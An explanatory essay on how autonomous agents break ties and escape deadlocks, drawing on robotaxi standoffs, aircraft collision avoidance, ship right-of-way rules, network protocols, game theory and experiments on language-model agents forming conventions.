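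Remote help can work well for hours and then fail quickly, because a queue grows only when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At 18 a minute, most cars get an answer promptly. At 25 a minute, the queue grows by five every minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another seven and a half minutes. The waiting cars may be blocking a junction. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars in March 2026. That may be enough when cars need help at different times, but on the evening of the power cut, one event made many of them request help at the same time.

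Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, so some cars must have stopped more than once. In over 96% of these stops, the car resumed driving by itself. The figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis given by KQED and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) is the number of stops, not cars. Waymo says that not all the stops happened at dark signals, since the count includes cars held up by ordinary congestion, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

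According to the SFCTA, the stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's emergency hotline 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

The cars were deferring to a remote employee rather than to each other, so two cars face to face at a dark junction might only have looked as if they were giving way. Some cars did block each other. A commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School discusses images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. It points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately.

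Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. According to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026), Waymo lawyer Allison Drutchas told a federal safety forum that the extra check had been counterproductive, and that in some places and at some times a car should "trust its opinion and proceed" without an answer. The car then follows the rules of a four-way stop, so whether it gets through depends on how well those rules determine who goes first.

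### Three companies on one street

Until recently, when two robotaxis met, they usually belonged to the same company. Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and Tesla now run driverless taxis on the same streets in Austin, Texas, where Tesla's Cybercab opened to the public in September 2026. In late October, a video showed one car from each company stuck on a narrow street with parked cars along both sides.

A video shows a Cybercab, a Zoox and a Waymo stuck on the same road. According to the person filming, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried to reverse out of the way, going back and forth several times without clearing the street. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网, which reports this account in *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), calls the incident a deadlock in which none of the cars would give way, though the Cybercab's attempts to reverse don't quite fit that description.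 Herger (2026) shares the video in *First Robotaxi Triell*, on his blog about driverless cars, and gives no cause. Neither account includes a statement from any of the three companies.

If the description is right, one car was pressing forward while another backed away, so the cars weren't simply giving way to each other. That would normally end a standoff at a doorway. It may have failed here because there were three vehicles and little room, so a car that reversed had nowhere useful to go. Or the cars may have kept reacting to each other's latest move. 凤凰网 blames the lack of any way for different companies' cars to negotiate. That is a plausible reason for the difficulty, but two Waymos had also got stuck, and they were from the same company.

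Another Austin standoff, a week or so later, had a simpler cause, a driving error. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) relays a Cybercab passenger's account. A Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with his car, while a second Waymo pulled up behind him. The Cybercab couldn't have given way, because the second Waymo left it no room to back up.

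In November a driver in San Francisco filmed 23 Waymos lined up behind a van on Brannan Street. Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, thinks the van was double-parked and a double solid line kept the cars from passing it. If so, the cars were obeying a road marking, not yielding to the van. A year earlier, Ludwick had said that Waymo's cars could now handle almost the same situation.

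## Which tie-breaking rules work, and what do they cost?

Two identical driverless cars need a tie-breaker, however assertive they are. Aircraft, ships and networked computers have used tie-breakers for decades. Some tie-breakers use a number that each agent carries, and others use the agents' positions, chance or which agent has the greater need. A rule works only if both agents reach the same answer about who goes first in every case that can arise.

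### The aircraft with the higher number reverses

TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, gives airline pilots last-minute instructions for avoiding another aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required it on airliners with more than 30 passenger seats since December 1993, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* (2009). An FAA booklet on the aviation safety site SKYbrary explains how two TCAS II units coordinate which aircraft climbs and which descends.

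Each system estimates how soon the two aircraft will be closest. When that time falls below a limit of 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude, the system compares climbing with descending. It normally chooses whichever gives more vertical separation, but it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation without doing so.

Two aircraft at the same height might both choose to climb. To prevent this, each aircraft's collision-avoidance system sends the other a radio message once a second, and a system that has chosen to climb restricts the other to descending. In most encounters, one system detects the threat slightly earlier and chooses first, and the other takes the opposite direction.

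If two aircraft choose at the same moment how to avoid each other, both may choose to climb, and each may then receive a message from the other restricting it to descending. If both obeyed, they would descend together. TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, breaks the tie by comparing the addresses of their transponders, the radios that identify them to others. Every aircraft has a different address, and only the one with the higher address reverses.

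If the encounter develops unexpectedly, the aircraft with the lower address can reverse its direction, and the other must then reverse too. The systems can make only one such reversal per encounter, so they can't keep swapping directions. Since November 2022, international standards have also covered a newer system, ACAS X, under *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency.

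An arbitrary number works well for aircraft because it usually matters little which one climbs and which descends. At a doorway, the loser has to wait, and a fixed ranking makes the same agents lose every time. Suppose a warehouse has 50 robots, and the one with the lower number always goes first. Robot 50 has to wait in every encounter, and if robots with lower numbers keep arriving, it may never get through. This is called starvation.

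One remedy is to reduce a waiting robot's number by 1 whenever another robot goes ahead of it, and to settle ties by the original numbers. After 50 robots have passed, robot 50's number is 0, which is lower than any newcomer's, so no robot that arrives later can overtake it. The robots then have to count how many others have gone ahead of each waiting robot, and agree on the count.

### One ship gives way and the other holds its course

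Under the international collision rules, which ship gives way depends mainly on the ships' positions, not on a numbered ranking. The UK text appears in the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *The Merchant Shipping (Distress Signals and Prevention of Collisions) Regulations 1996*. When the paths of two power-driven vessels cross, the one that has the other on its starboard (right) side must keep out of the way. An overtaking vessel must keep clear of the one ahead. Which of two sailing vessels gives way depends on the wind.

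Under the rules, the vessel that gives way must act early and substantially, while the other, called the stand-on vessel, must keep its course and speed. Extra courtesy can therefore break the rules and cause danger. If the give-way vessel turns to pass behind the stand-on vessel, and the stand-on vessel slows down to be helpful, it stays in the place where the give-way vessel was planning to pass.

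Another rule deals with hesitation by requiring a change of course or speed to be large enough for the other vessel to notice easily, and it warns against a series of small changes. Two robots that each move over slightly and then turn back do the opposite, because neither gives the other a clear signal.

When two vessels meet head-on, both turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side, like two people in a corridor who each step to their own right. The vessels don't need different roles for this to work.

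If the give-way vessel does nothing, the stand-on vessel may act as soon as that becomes clear, and must act once the two are so close that the give-way vessel can't prevent a collision alone. The rules therefore have a backup for a crew that ignores its duty. But the stand-on crew has to make a difficult judgement about when to stop waiting, and the other crew might finally respond at the same moment.

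The crews can also disagree about which rule applies. A vessel counts as overtaking if it comes from a direction more than 22.5 degrees behind a line straight out from the other's side. When a vessel approaches from behind and to the right of another, close to this limit, it must give way if it is overtaking, but the vessel ahead must give way if their paths are crossing. A crew that is unsure whether it is overtaking must assume that it is, but the crew ahead may judge the encounter a crossing, and then both give way. This is safer than both holding their course, and if both make large, early changes, each has a good chance of noticing what the other is doing.

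### Four cars at a crossroads

Many countries give priority to the car on the right at a junction without signs or signals. This works when two cars arrive together from neighbouring roads, or three arrive together at a crossroads, because one car has nobody on its right and goes first. But if four arrive together, each has a car on its right, so all four have to wait.

The rule settles which car yields in each neighbouring pair, but with four cars, each must yield to the next in a circle. Ranking the cars by number can't create such a circle, because any group of cars includes one with the lowest number.

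Ships can have the same problem. If three power-driven vessels head for one point from directions 120 degrees apart, each must give way to the vessel on its starboard side and hold its course for the one on its port side. The collision rules allow vessels to break them to avoid immediate danger, but the crews must then decide for themselves who moves. Drivers at the crossroads usually solve the problem when one waves another through.

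### A polite side and an impolite side

Two programs that can't use their positions to break a tie can still take different roles if they agree on them beforehand. WebRTC, a standard for audio and video calls between web browsers, uses this approach. Before a call can start or change, one browser sends an "offer" describing the connection and the other returns an "answer". If both send offers at once, the offers collide. Bruaroey (2019), in *Perfect negotiation in WebRTC*, compares this to two friends who start talking at the same time, stop, and each tell the other to go ahead. He writes that computers would "keep on doing it and never recover".

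His solution makes one browser polite and the other impolite. When their offers collide, the polite browser drops its own offer and answers the one it has received, while the impolite browser ignores the incoming offer and waits for an answer to its own. MDN's *Establishing a connection*, a guide for web developers, gives one program that both browsers can run, with a single setting that determines which is polite.

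The setting has to differ between the two browsers. Tracing the program through a collision shows what happens otherwise:

| Step | One polite, one impolite | Both polite | Both impolite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both send an offer | Both send an offer | Both send an offer |
| 2 | The polite browser drops its offer and answers the other's | Each drops its offer and answers the other's | Each ignores the other's offer |
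| 3 | The impolite browser accepts the answer | Each receives an answer to an offer it has dropped, and reports an error | Each keeps waiting for an answer |

Two impolite browsers deadlock. Two polite ones keep responding, but each has answered an offer that no longer exists. If both still have changes to make, each sends a new offer as soon as it can, and these may collide too. Differences in network delay could keep a later pair from colliding, but the program doesn't ensure this.

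When one browser is polite and the other is impolite, the polite one loses very little by giving way. Bruaroey explains that the polite browser only postpones its changes, because it automatically starts a new negotiation for them after the current one.

The browsers still need a way to decide which one is polite. BlogGeek.me's *Perfect Negotiation* notes that the choice is arbitrary as long as both sides know it in advance. MDN suggests giving the polite role to whichever browser connects first to the server that passes on their messages, or having the browsers exchange random numbers. Both methods are themselves tie-breakers, but the browsers need one only once, before any collision, and can then keep the same roles for the whole call.

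### How often should each agent go?

Agents without roles can choose at random. Suppose *n* agents wait at a doorway, and in each round every agent independently goes with probability *p*. If two or more go, they notice in time, back off and try again.

A particular agent goes alone with probability *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1), because it has to go and the other *n* − 1 have to wait. Any of the *n* agents could be the one that goes, so the chance that exactly one does is

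*np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1)

The derivative of this expression with respect to *p* is *n*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−2)(1 − *np*). It is positive when *p* is below 1/*n* and negative above that, so the chance of success is greatest at *p* = 1/*n*. The average number of rounds until somebody gets through is 1 divided by the chance of success.

| Agents | Chance that each goes | Chance that exactly one goes | Average rounds needed | Average clashes on the way |
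|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 9.5% | 10.5 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 41% | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 16% | 6.4 | 5.2 |

Two agents that each go only one time in twenty take about five times as long as two that toss a coin, but they clash far less often. The fastest *p* is therefore not always the best. Extra waiting is worthwhile if a clash would dent a car, but speed matters more if a clash only loses a message that a computer can resend.

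The first success doesn't take much longer in a larger group, provided that the agents adjust *p* to the group's size. At *p* = 1/*n*, the chance of success in each round never falls below about 37%, so the average wait stays under 2.8 rounds for any number of agents. Getting everyone through takes longer, about 10 rounds on average for five agents that reset *p* each time one leaves.

### Ethernet and the unknown crowd

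Setting *p* = 1/*n* requires a count of the waiting agents. Computers sharing one cable on an early Ethernet network had no such count, so they used collisions as a rough sign of it. After its first collision, a computer waited 0 or 1 time slots, chosen at random. After a second collision in a row it chose from 0 to 3 slots, after a third from 0 to 7, and so on, up to a range of 0 to 1,023. After 16 failed attempts it discarded the message. Modern networks mostly give each computer its own link to a switch, so they seldom need this procedure.

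Two computers whose transmissions have just collided will choose the same slot with probability ½ on their first retry, ¼ on the second and ⅛ on the third. The chance that they collide on all three is ½ × ¼ × ⅛, or 1 in 64.

The procedure can be unfair over a short period. Suppose computer A wins the first retry and immediately sends another message, which collides with B's waiting message. This is the first collision for A's new message, so A chooses between 0 and 1. It is the second for B's message, so B chooses from 0 to 3. A gets the earlier slot with probability ⅝ and B with probability ⅛, and they collide again with probability ¼. Each further loss widens B's range. B will probably get through eventually, but the random choice doesn't limit how long it might wait.

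### Waiting times that can't overlap

Internet telephony has a rule that combines random waits with roles. The Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) is a standard for setting up and changing calls. Rosenberg (2002), in *SIP*, specifies what to do when both parties try to change a call at once, for example by adding video. Each receives the other's request while its own is still pending and rejects it with an error message. Both then wait before trying again:

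- The party that generated the call's identifier waits for a random time between 2.1 and 4 seconds.
- The other party waits for a random time between 0 and 2 seconds.

The ranges don't overlap, so one wait is always at least a tenth of a second longer than the other. If messages take no more than 50 milliseconds each way and processing time is negligible, the faster party's second request will arrive before the slower party sends its own, so the two can't collide again.

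On a slower connection, the rule no longer guarantees that the requests won't collide again, but another collision is still unlikely. If messages take 150 milliseconds and both waits start together, the requests collide again in fewer than one case in 2,000. If both parties had chosen any time between 0 and 4 seconds, they would collide in about 7% of cases. The drawback of having roles is that the party that generated the identifier waits about 3 seconds on average, while the other waits about 1.

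All this depends on both parties following the specification. A bug report for Asterisk, an open-source telephone program, quotes code that chose among only five waiting times and ignored who had generated the identifier. Two copies of that program would pick the same waiting time one time in five. The code's rule for avoiding collisions is plausible, but it omits the part of the official rule that separates the two parties.

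### Who needs to go first?

Breaking ties by address or coin toss does not account for which agent has more to lose by waiting. In studies published in 2000 and 2005, Richard Vaughan and colleagues had the less "aggressive" robot yield. Aggression here is just a number that the robots compare, and a designer can base it on something useful, such as how much work a robot would waste by backing out.

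Suppose two robots enter opposite ends of a 20-metre corridor that is wide enough for only one, and they meet when A has travelled 15 metres and B has travelled 5. Backing out would add 30 metres to A's journey, because A would have to reverse 15 metres and then cover them again, but it would add only 10 to B's. Choosing by coin toss would add 20 metres on average, so making the robot that has travelled less give way halves the extra distance.

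This rule still needs a backup. Robots that meet exactly halfway have equal claims, and robots that meet close to halfway might measure the distances slightly differently, so each calculates that the other should back out. Giving each robot a fixed number can break a tie, but it doesn't help if the robots reach different answers about whether they are tied.

Agents can't see all of each other's needs. A delivery robot with a deadline, for instance, might have to announce how urgent its task is. If announcements carry no penalty and the most urgent agent goes first, selfish agents have a reason to exaggerate. On a scale from 1 to 10, they all announce 10 and tie. Deferential agents may instead play down their needs, and they also tie if they all announce 1.

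An auction can give agents a reason to bid honestly. Suppose the higher bidder goes first and pays the amount the other one bid. A would lose 5 by waiting, and B would lose 3. If both bid those amounts, A goes first and pays 3. If B exaggerates and bids 6, it goes first but pays 5 to avoid a loss of 3. If A bids only 2 while B bids honestly, A has to wait and loses 5, although it could have gone first for 3. The pair then loses 5 to waiting instead of 3.

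The auction needs a common currency and someone to collect payments, and an agent with a large budget can keep buying priority. Road traffic mostly handles urgency more simply, through laws that reserve sirens for emergency vehicles and punish drivers who misuse them. This works when few agents have a special claim and others can check it, but it gives ordinary drivers no way to signal that they are in a hurry.

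### Finding a loop of waiting agents

A system can end standoffs when they happen instead of preventing every one. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for teams in video games. A language model acts as a central coordinator and gives each agent a list of actions, which can include waiting until a particular teammate has started or finished something.

A separate program keeps a graph with an arrow from each waiting agent to the one it is waiting for. Before the program adds an arrow from A to B, it follows the existing arrows from B. If they lead back to A, the new arrow would complete a loop in which no agent can move, so the program requests a new plan from the coordinator. Each agent normally waits for only one other, so the search takes no more steps than there are agents.

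The four cars at the crossroads would form such a loop. The car from the south waits for the one from the east, which waits for the one from the north, which waits for the one from the west. The program finds the loop as soon as the car from the west starts waiting for the one from the south.

The program can find the loop only because every agent's waits are recorded explicitly in a graph it can read. Two cars from different companies share no such graph. Agents in livelock may not appear in the graph either, because they are acting rather than waiting for each other. You and colleagues also exclude agents that are waiting for a condition in the game, such as a pot of soup being ready. A separate detector, which checks whether events have made the plan out of date, may catch those cases.

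On a standard version of the cooking game Overcooked, the full system completed 96% of its tasks. The experiments don't show how much of this came from finding loops, because the variants differed in when they replanned and in how they trained the coordinator. They do show that replanning too often can be harmful. When the trained coordinator replanned at fixed intervals, its success rate dropped to 18% with one interval and 29% with another. With an untrained coordinator, the rate fell only from 92% to 88% and 83%. You and colleagues attribute the harm to unnecessary replanning that disrupts work already under way.

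### Time limits and referees

An agent that can't see a loop can still notice that nothing has happened for a while, and move once a time limit has passed. But two cars with the same limit will start together, so their limits have to differ by more than the time one car needs to notice that the other has moved.

Suppose two cars each choose a random limit between 5 and 8 seconds on how long they will wait, and each takes 0.3 seconds to detect that the other has moved. They still start together in 19% of encounters. Choosing between 5 and 20 seconds reduces this to 4%, but raises the average wait before either car moves from 6 seconds to 10. A timer also doesn't distinguish a car that is stuck from one that has a good reason to wait, such as a pedestrian whom only that car can see.

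A referee, human or automatic, can choose who goes. Even a simple rule works if the referee can reach both agents and has enough authority that both obey. This method fails when the connection fails or when too many agents need help at once, as happened to Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco power cut.

A referee can also contradict another tie-breaker. In July 2002, TCAS issued a command to climb to the crew of a Russian airliner and a command to descend to the crew of a cargo jet. An air traffic controller had just told the airliner to descend. The airliner's crew followed the controller and the cargo jet's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board.

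According to the FAA booklet, pilots should follow TCAS if it conflicts with the controller, and a controller who knows that a crew is responding to TCAS must not give that crew a contrary instruction. The booklet also describes a weakness in earlier versions of TCAS, which appeared when two aircraft were close in height and moving in the same vertical direction, but only one pilot was following the instructions. Version 7.1 detects this pattern and can reverse the instruction to that pilot.

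Pilots can also misunderstand TCAS instructions. Some who heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" climbed or descended faster when they should have done so more slowly, so version 7.1 replaced it with "Level off, level off". TCAS also can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, so pilots still have to look out of the window.

### Comparing the rules

Many working systems combine several of these rules. TCAS usually relies on which aircraft detects the threat first and uses the addresses only when both choose at once. SIP uses roles to give each side a random wait from a separate range. Each guarantee in the table holds only if all the agents follow the rule and have what the rule requires.

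| Rule | What it needs | What it guarantees | What it costs and how it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking (TCAS addresses) | A different number for each agent, known to the others | One agent always ranks first, with no ties or circles | Low-ranked agents can starve if they keep losing |
| Roles by position (ships, priority to the right) | The same view of who is where | Clear roles for a pair that agrees on the situation | Circles in larger groups, and disagreement in borderline cases |
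| Roles set in advance (WebRTC) | Contact before the conflict, and exactly one polite side | The same side wins every collision | Collisions have no winner if both sides have the same role |
| Random choice (Ethernet) | Independent draws and safe retries | Success becomes ever more likely with more attempts | Clashes, and no fixed limit on waiting |
| Separate random waits (SIP) | Roles, and messages faster than the gap between the waits | The second attempts don't collide | One side always waits longer |
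| Greatest need first | Comparable and honest claims | The agent with most to lose goes first, apart from ties | False claims, excessive modesty and the cost of checking |
| Graph of waiting agents (SyncPlan) | Explicit waits and a program that sees them all | Finds every loop of agents waiting for each other | Misses livelock, and someone must still choose who moves |
| Time limit | A clock, and limits that differ enough | No agent waits for ever without trying to move | False alarms, and equal limits make agents start together |
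| Referee | Contact with every agent, and authority over them | A decision whenever the referee is available | Delay, overload and conflicting instructions |

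## How do agents settle on a convention that nobody designed?

Many conventions have no author, unlike the right-of-way rules for ships and aircraft, which committees wrote. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of such conventions in *Convention* (1969). Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, paraphrases his definition of a convention as a pattern of behaviour that is customary, expected and self-enforcing, because each person has good reason to conform if the others will.

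"Keep right" and "the car going uphill goes first" both fit this definition. A population can reach "keep right" just by copying, but copying doesn't determine which of two people at a doorway should wait.

### Why copying fails at a doorway

Suppose people in a town keep passing strangers on the pavement. They remember which side others took and choose the side that would have avoided the most collisions. If 60% keep right, keeping right works better, so more people do it, and the majority grows until it includes everyone.

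At the doorway, the same kind of learning works against the majority. With the earlier yielding game's payoffs (3 for going first, 2 for going second, 0 if both yield and −10 for a collision), going is the better choice only if fewer than one in five of the others go. People therefore learn to go when the share who go is below 20% and to yield when it is above, which pushes the share towards 20%. Selfish agents go equally often when they randomise. At that rate, most meetings still end with both people yielding.

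To do better, the two people need a difference that both can see, and they need to agree on what it means.

### Turning a lucky round into a precedent

Two agents that meet repeatedly can get such a difference by chance. Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied players with identical preferences who choose at random until their choices happen to fit together, then use that round as a precedent to coordinate.

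In the simplest case, two agents succeed if exactly one of them goes, and each gets 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, whichever one goes. If each tosses a coin every round to decide whether to go, half of all pairs succeed in the first round and seven in eight succeed within three. After a success, one agent remembers having gone and the other remembers having yielded. Both can then follow the same rule, "do what you did last time", and still take different roles.

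Over two rounds, agents that toss a coin each time get an average total of 1 each. Agents that use the precedent succeed in the second round with probability ¾, which raises their average total to 1.25.

But they could also swap roles after a success, which works just as well if both do it. If one repeats and the other swaps, both go or both yield, and their average total drops to 0.75, less than if they had ignored the past. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, argue that more successes don't solve this problem, because any finite record fits many patterns that differ in what comes next. They conclude that players must share some convention before they can learn a new one from precedents.

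### Taking turns

*Breaking the Symmetry* (Bhaskar, 1997) shows that a slight conflict of interest can settle whether to repeat or swap. Ana and Ben's assistants have such a conflict, because each client values a shared dinner at 3 if it is at their own favourite restaurant and at 2 if it is at the other's. Suppose there are two dinners and each assistant cares only about its own client.

| What they do after a successful first dinner | Chance that each insists on its client's favourite at first | Chance that the clients meet at the first dinner | Average total for each client |
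|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it and choose at random again | 60% | 48% | 2.40 |
| Book the same restaurant again | 63% | 47% | 2.97 |
| Book the other restaurant | 50% | 50% | 3.10 |

If the assistants plan to repeat the first success, whoever wins the first dinner also wins the second, so each has more reason to insist. If they plan to swap, each client gets 5 in total whichever restaurant comes first, so neither assistant has a reason to insist.

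Bhaskar proves that swapping is also better in two-round games like the doorway, for a slightly different reason. With the doorway payoffs, exactly one agent gets through in the first round less often when the agents plan to swap (36% against 41%). But they also collide less often (6% against 9%) and end up slightly better off overall. In an endless series of meetings, patient players have infinitely many equally good ways to share the better role, so they again have to agree on one.

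Lau and Mui (2005), in *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems*, analyse the most familiar pattern: players choose at random until their choices fit, then alternate every round. They show that this gives both players more than alternating in longer blocks. If Ana and Ben's assistants value each dinner at 90% of the one before, then by Lau and Mui's formula each insists 53% of the time at first, instead of 60%. The paper also cites a 1997 experiment in which many people who played versions of Chicken alternated every round.

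Alternation is also fair, because each client averages 2.5 per dinner once it begins, whereas repeating the first success gives one client 3 and the other 2 every time. But the random phase is more dangerous at a doorway than in Lau and Mui's game, where every failure just scores 0. Alternation also requires partners to recognise each other and remember whose turn it is, which two cars at a junction usually can't do.

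### Assertive and yielding types

In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the Hawk-Dove game, which biologists use to model encounters between strangers. Two animals compete for something worth *V*. A hawk fights for it, and a dove retreats if the other animal attacks.

- If a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets *V* and the dove gets 0.
- If two doves meet, they share, and each gets *V*/2 on average.
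- If two hawks meet, one wins *V* and the other suffers an injury that costs *C*, so each gets (*V* − *C*)/2 on average.

The animals don't need to reason, because the more successful type leaves more offspring. If a share *p* of the population are hawks, a hawk gets *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V* on average and a dove gets (1 − *p*)*V*/2. When an injury costs more than the prize is worth, the two averages are equal at

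*p* = *V*/*C*

If the prize adds 2 to an animal's payoff and an injury subtracts 10, the population settles at one-fifth hawks. If hawks become more common than that, they fight each other too often and their share falls. If they become rarer, they meet mostly doves and their share rises.

The doorway can have a similar mix of agents that always go and agents that always yield. A single assertive agent would do very well among yielders, but its advantage would disappear as others copied it. The mix works less well at the doorway than among animals, because two doves can share a prize, while two yielders get nothing. The mix helps only when an assertive agent happens to meet a yielding one.

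### Whoever arrived first

Maynard Smith also described a strategy he called "bourgeois" because it resembles respect for property. An animal that follows it fights if it arrived first and retreats if it arrived second. Both animals must be able to detect which arrived first, but the first needn't be stronger or needier.

At the doorway, this becomes "whoever arrived first goes". Suppose everyone else follows the rule, and an agent arrives first half the time. Its average payoff is then:

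- 2.5 if it follows the rule too
- −3.5 if it always goes
- 1 if it always yields

No agent gains by breaking the rule. An agent that always yields also hurts its partner, which gets 0 instead of 2 whenever the yielding agent arrives first and won't go. The opposite rule, "whoever arrived last goes", would be just as stable, so either one is a convention in Lewis's sense.

The rule works less well when agents arrive at nearly the same time, because they can misjudge who was first. If each agent independently makes this mistake in 5% of meetings, both go in about 5% of meetings and both yield in about another 5%. Their joint payoff falls from 5 to about 3.6, still far above the 0.80 that selfish agents get without a rule.

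### Learning from other people's encounters

Adaptive play, a model that the economist Peyton Young published in 1993, shows how a population might come to attach a meaning to such a difference. Aurell and Karreskog (2020), in *Stochastic Stability of a Recency Weighted Sampling Dynamic*, compare its players to house buyers, who may never have bid before but know how some earlier sales went. With drivers and pedestrians at an unmarked crossing, the model works like this:

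1. One driver and one pedestrian meet. Each of them plays only once.
2. Each knows about a random sample of recent encounters, and expects the other to act as people in that role did in the sample.
3. Each chooses the best response to that expectation, but occasionally makes a mistake and acts at random.
4. Their encounter joins the record, and the oldest one drops out.

Because the roles are visible, agents can now learn a convention. If most drivers go, pedestrians learn to wait, which teaches later drivers to go. A "pedestrians first" convention can arise in the same way.

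Mistakes determine which convention lasts. Suppose the driver has the usual doorway payoffs, while a pedestrian standing in the rain gets 8 for going first, 2 for going second and −90 for a collision. The pedestrian should then go only if fewer than 8% of drivers do, while the driver should go if fewer than 20% of pedestrians do. With samples of 14 encounters, two drivers who go by mistake can be enough to make a pedestrian wait, but making a driver wait takes three such pedestrians. Pedestrians give way more readily because a collision is worse for them, so "drivers first" is harder to overturn. When mistakes are rare, it prevails nearly all the time, even though it gives the pair a total of only 5, compared with 10 under "pedestrians first".

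Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, writes that such a population typically goes through long periods of stability with occasional sudden shifts. He notes that the most durable convention isn't necessarily the best one.

People who know less can also end up with a worse deal. Young reports a bargaining experiment by Edoardo Gallo in which groups of six buyers each bargained over 17 units with a computerised seller. In some groups, every buyer saw what the seller had demanded from four other buyers, while in others, five of the six saw this for only one. Buyers demanded about 10% more in the better-informed groups, as the theory predicts, because a few tough demands from the seller can sway a buyer who has seen only a small sample. A shared norm emerged in 11 of 13 trials, after 33 rounds on average, which would be slow if every failed round were a collision.

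### Which side do pedestrians choose?

Real pedestrians have side preferences. In 2009 Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues published experiments in which volunteers in France walked along a corridor, either past a person standing still or towards someone coming the other way. The volunteers preferred the right, and the preference was stronger when both people were walking.

Repeated attempts to pass can strengthen a mild preference for one side. Suppose each walker steps right with probability 60%, and both choose again if they block each other. On each attempt, they have a 36% chance of passing on the right and a 16% chance of passing on the left, so 69% of pairs eventually pass on the right. If people learn from these encounters, the preference can keep growing.

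An experiment in one country can't show where the preference came from, since the rules of road traffic may have taught it.

### Language models agree on a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested whether language-model agents can form conventions without a leader. Most populations had 24 agents, all running the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its own last five interactions, but its instructions didn't mention a wider population.

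The populations settled on a single name by about round 15 with three of the four models. They took longer with Llama 2, the oldest. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed on a name, in a similar number of rounds.

When populations of Llama 3.1 agents chose between the names Q and M, all 40 settled on M, even though agents with no history chose each name about equally often. Testing single agents without any history would therefore have missed this collective bias. Ashery and colleagues traced it to the way agents responded to mixed experiences. After two failures, an agent that had played M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, while an agent that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time.

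They then added agents that always used the rival name, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention.

| Model | Population | Needed to overturn the favoured name, M | Needed to overturn the other name, Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

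The zero means that Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q by themselves. For every model except Llama 3, the committed agents had only 30 rounds, so smaller groups might have succeeded with more time.

These results don't show that language-model agents can learn who should yield. In a naming game, both agents get the same reward for choosing the same name, so an agent can safely copy a name that worked. If two agents at a doorway both copied a "go" that had worked, they would collide.

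Even in the naming game, the agents relied on changing partners to settle on a name. After one failure, Llama 3.1 agents switched to their partner's name about 97% of the time. At that rate, if the same two agents had met again immediately, they would have swapped names and failed again about 95% of the time, like two people who both sidestep in a corridor and still block each other.

### Ten rounds of Battle of the Sexes

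In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) tested a game that more closely resembles yielding. Pairs of agents running the same model played ten rounds of Battle of the Sexes without communicating. If both chose the same option, one agent earned 10 and the other 7. The tests covered four models, five languages and agents told to be either cooperative or selfish.

Coordination improved over the ten rounds with every model, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination, and OpenAI's GPT-4 model reached a moderate level. Mistral Large still often failed to coordinate, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Instructing the agents to be selfish sharply reduced coordination.

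Repeated play therefore helped, but precedents may not explain all of the success, because Claude agents already coordinated fairly well in the first round, before they had any history. They may have both tended to pick the first option in the instructions, or used the labels "agent1" and "agent2" as roles. Buscemi and colleagues don't report whether successful pairs took turns or one agent kept getting its favourite, so the experiment doesn't show how fair the results were. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies with much more capable ones, so the exact figures may not apply to current agents.

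### When two conventions meet

Separate groups can each settle on a convention that works well until the groups meet. Young describes an experiment in which Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli had people suggest names for a face. When anyone could meet anyone, a single name took over by round 24. In a ring where people met only their four nearest neighbours, five local names had emerged by round 10, with contested borders between them. Australia's railways had a more expensive version of this problem because New South Wales and Victoria used different track gauges.

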